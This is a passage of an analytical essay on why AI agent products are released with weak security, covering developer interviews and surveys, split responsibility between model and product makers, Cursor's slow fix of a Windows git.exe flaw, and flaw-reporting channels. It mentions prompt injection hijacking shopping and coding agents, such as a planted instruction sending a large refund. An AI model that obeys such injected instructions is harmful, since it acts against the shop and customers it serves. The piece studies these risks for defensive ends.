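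Lack of training is a weaker explanation for poor security at a large company. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different agent-building teams for *The Perils of Agency*. IBM had an AI ethics board and internal tools for governing AI, and all the developers had worked on reducing risks. Their main complaint, made by 22 of them, was that extra controls made engineering more expensive. Twelve said controls could make the agent perform worse, and one developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Nine mentioned time pressure.

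Fifteen developers said they had little ownership of some risks, often because another team had built the component. One team relied on a tool with a vulnerability that the tool's developers did not consider a priority, so the team had to look for a workaround. Another developer said that few senior colleagues had built agents and that "there's no one ready to take the responsibility". Developers also lacked reliable ways to check whether their controls worked. These counts cover problems raised by people at one company and don't measure how often each problem leads a company to skip a test.

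Knowing about a risk doesn't always make people careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey of about 200 developers who use coding agents. More than 60% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands and excessive permissions. Yet 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote often let it take at least one type of action without checking closely. Amazon and Microsoft employ many security specialists and still released their MCP servers and Copilot with security flaws. Training would probably help independent developers most, while developers at large companies seem to need time and authority more than knowledge.

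### How a test of the model replaces a test of the product

Responsibility for security becomes even less clear when several companies build one product. For AI agents, the Frontier Model Forum divides it among the model's developer, the deployer, the providers of tools and harnesses, the outside services the agent deals with, and the user. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, planning and use of tools.

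According to the Forum, the model and the harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, while conventional controls work well on the tools and the environment where the agent runs. Those controls also determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do. In the online shop, the model's developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, but only the people who build and run the assistant can limit its refunds. The Forum's members develop models, so they benefit from assigning much of the security work to others. Their technical point is still correct, because a model's developer can't inspect every shop's refund function.

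This arrangement makes it easy to mistake a test of the model for a test of the product. Most agents run on the same few models, so a few developers can test the models used in many products and publish the results. Suppose the shop asks the maker of its assistant about security, and the maker sends a link to the model's system card. The shop's manager finds pages of prompt injection results and approves the purchase. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody has tested whether a customer can send a £10,000 refund to a stranger's account.

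Testing the whole product is also harder to organise. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company like HubSpot can't foresee every agent that customers will build on its platform, and that the customers can't inspect the underlying model. The Forum adds that many security problems in agents have no standard tests yet, so a buyer can't ask for a test score.

However, conventional products also combine parts from many companies, and some serious failures happened where a single company controlled almost everything. For example, DeepSeek trained its own model and still left its database open. Divided responsibility explains the MCP launch function much better, because the kit makers and the application makers each expected the other to check the command.

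### The unrepaired flaw in Cursor

Companies don't always fix flaws they know about. On 15 December 2025, the security company Mindgard found that the code editor Cursor could run a stranger's program on Windows. When a developer opened a project, Cursor searched for Git in several places, including the project's folder. If that folder contained a malicious program named git.exe, Cursor ran it without the developer's approval. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, and new calculator windows kept appearing while the project was open.

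Mindgard, which found the flaw, describes what followed in *Cursor 0day*. It wrote to Cursor's published security address the same day, received no confirmation and eventually asked publicly for a contact. Cursor's head of security then explained that an automated step had failed, and invited Mindgard to resubmit the report through a private bug bounty programme on the platform HackerOne. The programme first rejected the report as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard says it heard nothing more, and it published the flaw on 14 July 2026. Cursor had released many new versions by then. Mindgard's post gives the number as both "197+" and "more than 70".

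In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor defended its decision that the flaw was out of scope. It said that customers choose which projects to open under a "shared responsibility model", and that the flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder containing a malicious file with that exact name. A setting called Workspace Trust would have protected customers who turned it on. Cursor also admitted that it had not answered the researcher promptly.

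The narrow conditions reduce the number of likely victims. But programmers routinely open strangers' projects, and few would expect an editor to run a program because it is in the folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), the entry on the website of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as high severity, 8.8 out of 10 on the older of two scales. The mistake doesn't involve a model, and developers of conventional software have long known that their software shouldn't search for programs in untrusted folders.

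Cursor changed its editor so that it no longer looks for Git in the open folder, and announced the change in August. In a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer wrote that the press had quoted Cursor as saying it "addressed" the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. The customer's security team had stopped using Cursor because the team could find no official statement to check. Cursor confirmed in the thread that the fix did not depend on Workspace Trust.

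If the July date is right, Cursor fixed the flaw seven months after the first report, just before the flaw became public. This suggests that publicity, or the threat of it, mattered more than the report. Mindgard sells security tests for AI, so it benefits from such a story, but Cursor has not disputed the delay. Cursor did not ignore every report. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* (2026) describes how the company worked with researchers at Novee on a different flaw and fixed it in February, while Mindgard was still waiting.

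### Where to report a flaw

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI in their policies, and those vendors differed on which flaws they accepted reports of. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaks in 27%, so a researcher may not know whether a company will treat a finding as a flaw.

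*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Companies that receive a report don't usually pass it on, so someone who finds a prompt that works against five companies' models has to file five reports. Longpre and others have proposed a shared reporting system.

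Users of their open-source form first select the kind of problem they have found, then see only the relevant questions. The form produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format, which users can send to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. The researchers consulted 49 experts on the design, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, companies that would receive such reports.

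The form would save reporters a lot of repeated work. It would have helped Mindgard less, because Cursor had the details and didn't act on them. Sending a copy to a body such as CERT/CC could put some pressure on a company, but a better form can't make the company assign an engineer to fix the flaw.

### A new industry or a new technology

Perhaps none of this is unique to AI. Early online shops were often vulnerable to SQL injection. Manufacturers sold internet-connected cameras and routers with factory-set passwords, and in 2016 the Mirai malware used such passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. Anderson described the habit of shipping first and fixing later more than twenty years before ChatGPT. On this view, AI companies are careless because they are young and growing fast, and they will improve as Microsoft did.

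Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI vendors that have a reporting channel with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that have a bug bounty programme, and attribute the gap to young companies putting growth first. The gap is small given that the Fortune 100 are among the largest companies in the United States, and it may reflect company size more than anything about AI.

The rival view is that the technology itself makes AI products harder to secure. Prompt injection has no lasting repair, and a new model can undo the results of earlier tests. A fair trial of the two explanations would give the same testers equal time and access to several groups of products:

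| Comparison | Result if the industry's youth is the cause | Result if the technology is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI and conventional products from companies of similar age and size | About as many serious flaws in both | More in the AI products |
| AI products from young and established companies | Fewer at the established companies | About as many at both |
| The same companies' AI products over several years | All kinds of flaw become rarer | Ordinary flaws become rarer, but prompt injection persists |

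Cobalt may already have some of the necessary records. If enough of its customers paid for tests of both an AI product and a conventional one, Cobalt could compare the two within each company, which would remove most differences in staff, budget and attitude.

The cases so far suggest different causes for different flaws. Open databases and missing permission checks look like carelessness, and not only at new companies, since the forgotten McHire login dated from 2019 or earlier. EchoLeak is the best evidence that the technology itself is a cause, because it got past an experienced maker's defences, though the attack also needed an ordinary gap in a link filter.

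Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's list ranked prompt injection the top risk for the third year in a row, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Victims may never notice or report an attack, because a successful injection can look like normal agent behavior. Practitioners may also overrate the danger.

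The two explanations also overlap, because AI lets people release software without first learning to secure it. Microsoft could require its Windows developers to take security training, but nobody can require it of the independent developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed, and more developers like them will keep entering the industry. Experienced companies may therefore improve while a large part of the industry stays inexperienced.

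### Early release as a trade

Some insecurity may be acceptable if it lets people get a useful product sooner. A developer who tries Langflow on a laptop with no private data gains convenience from automatic login and risks little. Controls can also make a product worse, as the IBM developers said. One of them argued that "if it's transparent, people can take the risk". An adult who understands a tool's dangers should arguably be free to use it.

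Anderson's paper even contains an argument that more testing may achieve very little. Imagine a program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (Anderson gives the defender 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions lead to the lower figures, which make his point stronger.)

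This calculation treats every bug as equally hard to find. But anyone who looked could have found DeepSeek's open database within minutes, and a maker can remove this kind of flaw with an hour of testing. Anderson also suggests ways to improve the defender's odds, such as making the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly.

The people who accept the risks of weak security are often not the ones who bear them. In the survey of coding agent users, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Skipping a close review saves the developer a few minutes, but a patient may be harmed if the system fails. Job applicants who used McHire also gained nothing from its weak login, and fixing it later could not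 have protected any addresses that a thief had already copied.

Releasing an AI product with weak security is most defensible when users know about the risk, can limit it, and would suffer most of the harm themselves. When other people would suffer the harm, the history of cash machines suggests that the company should pay for it.
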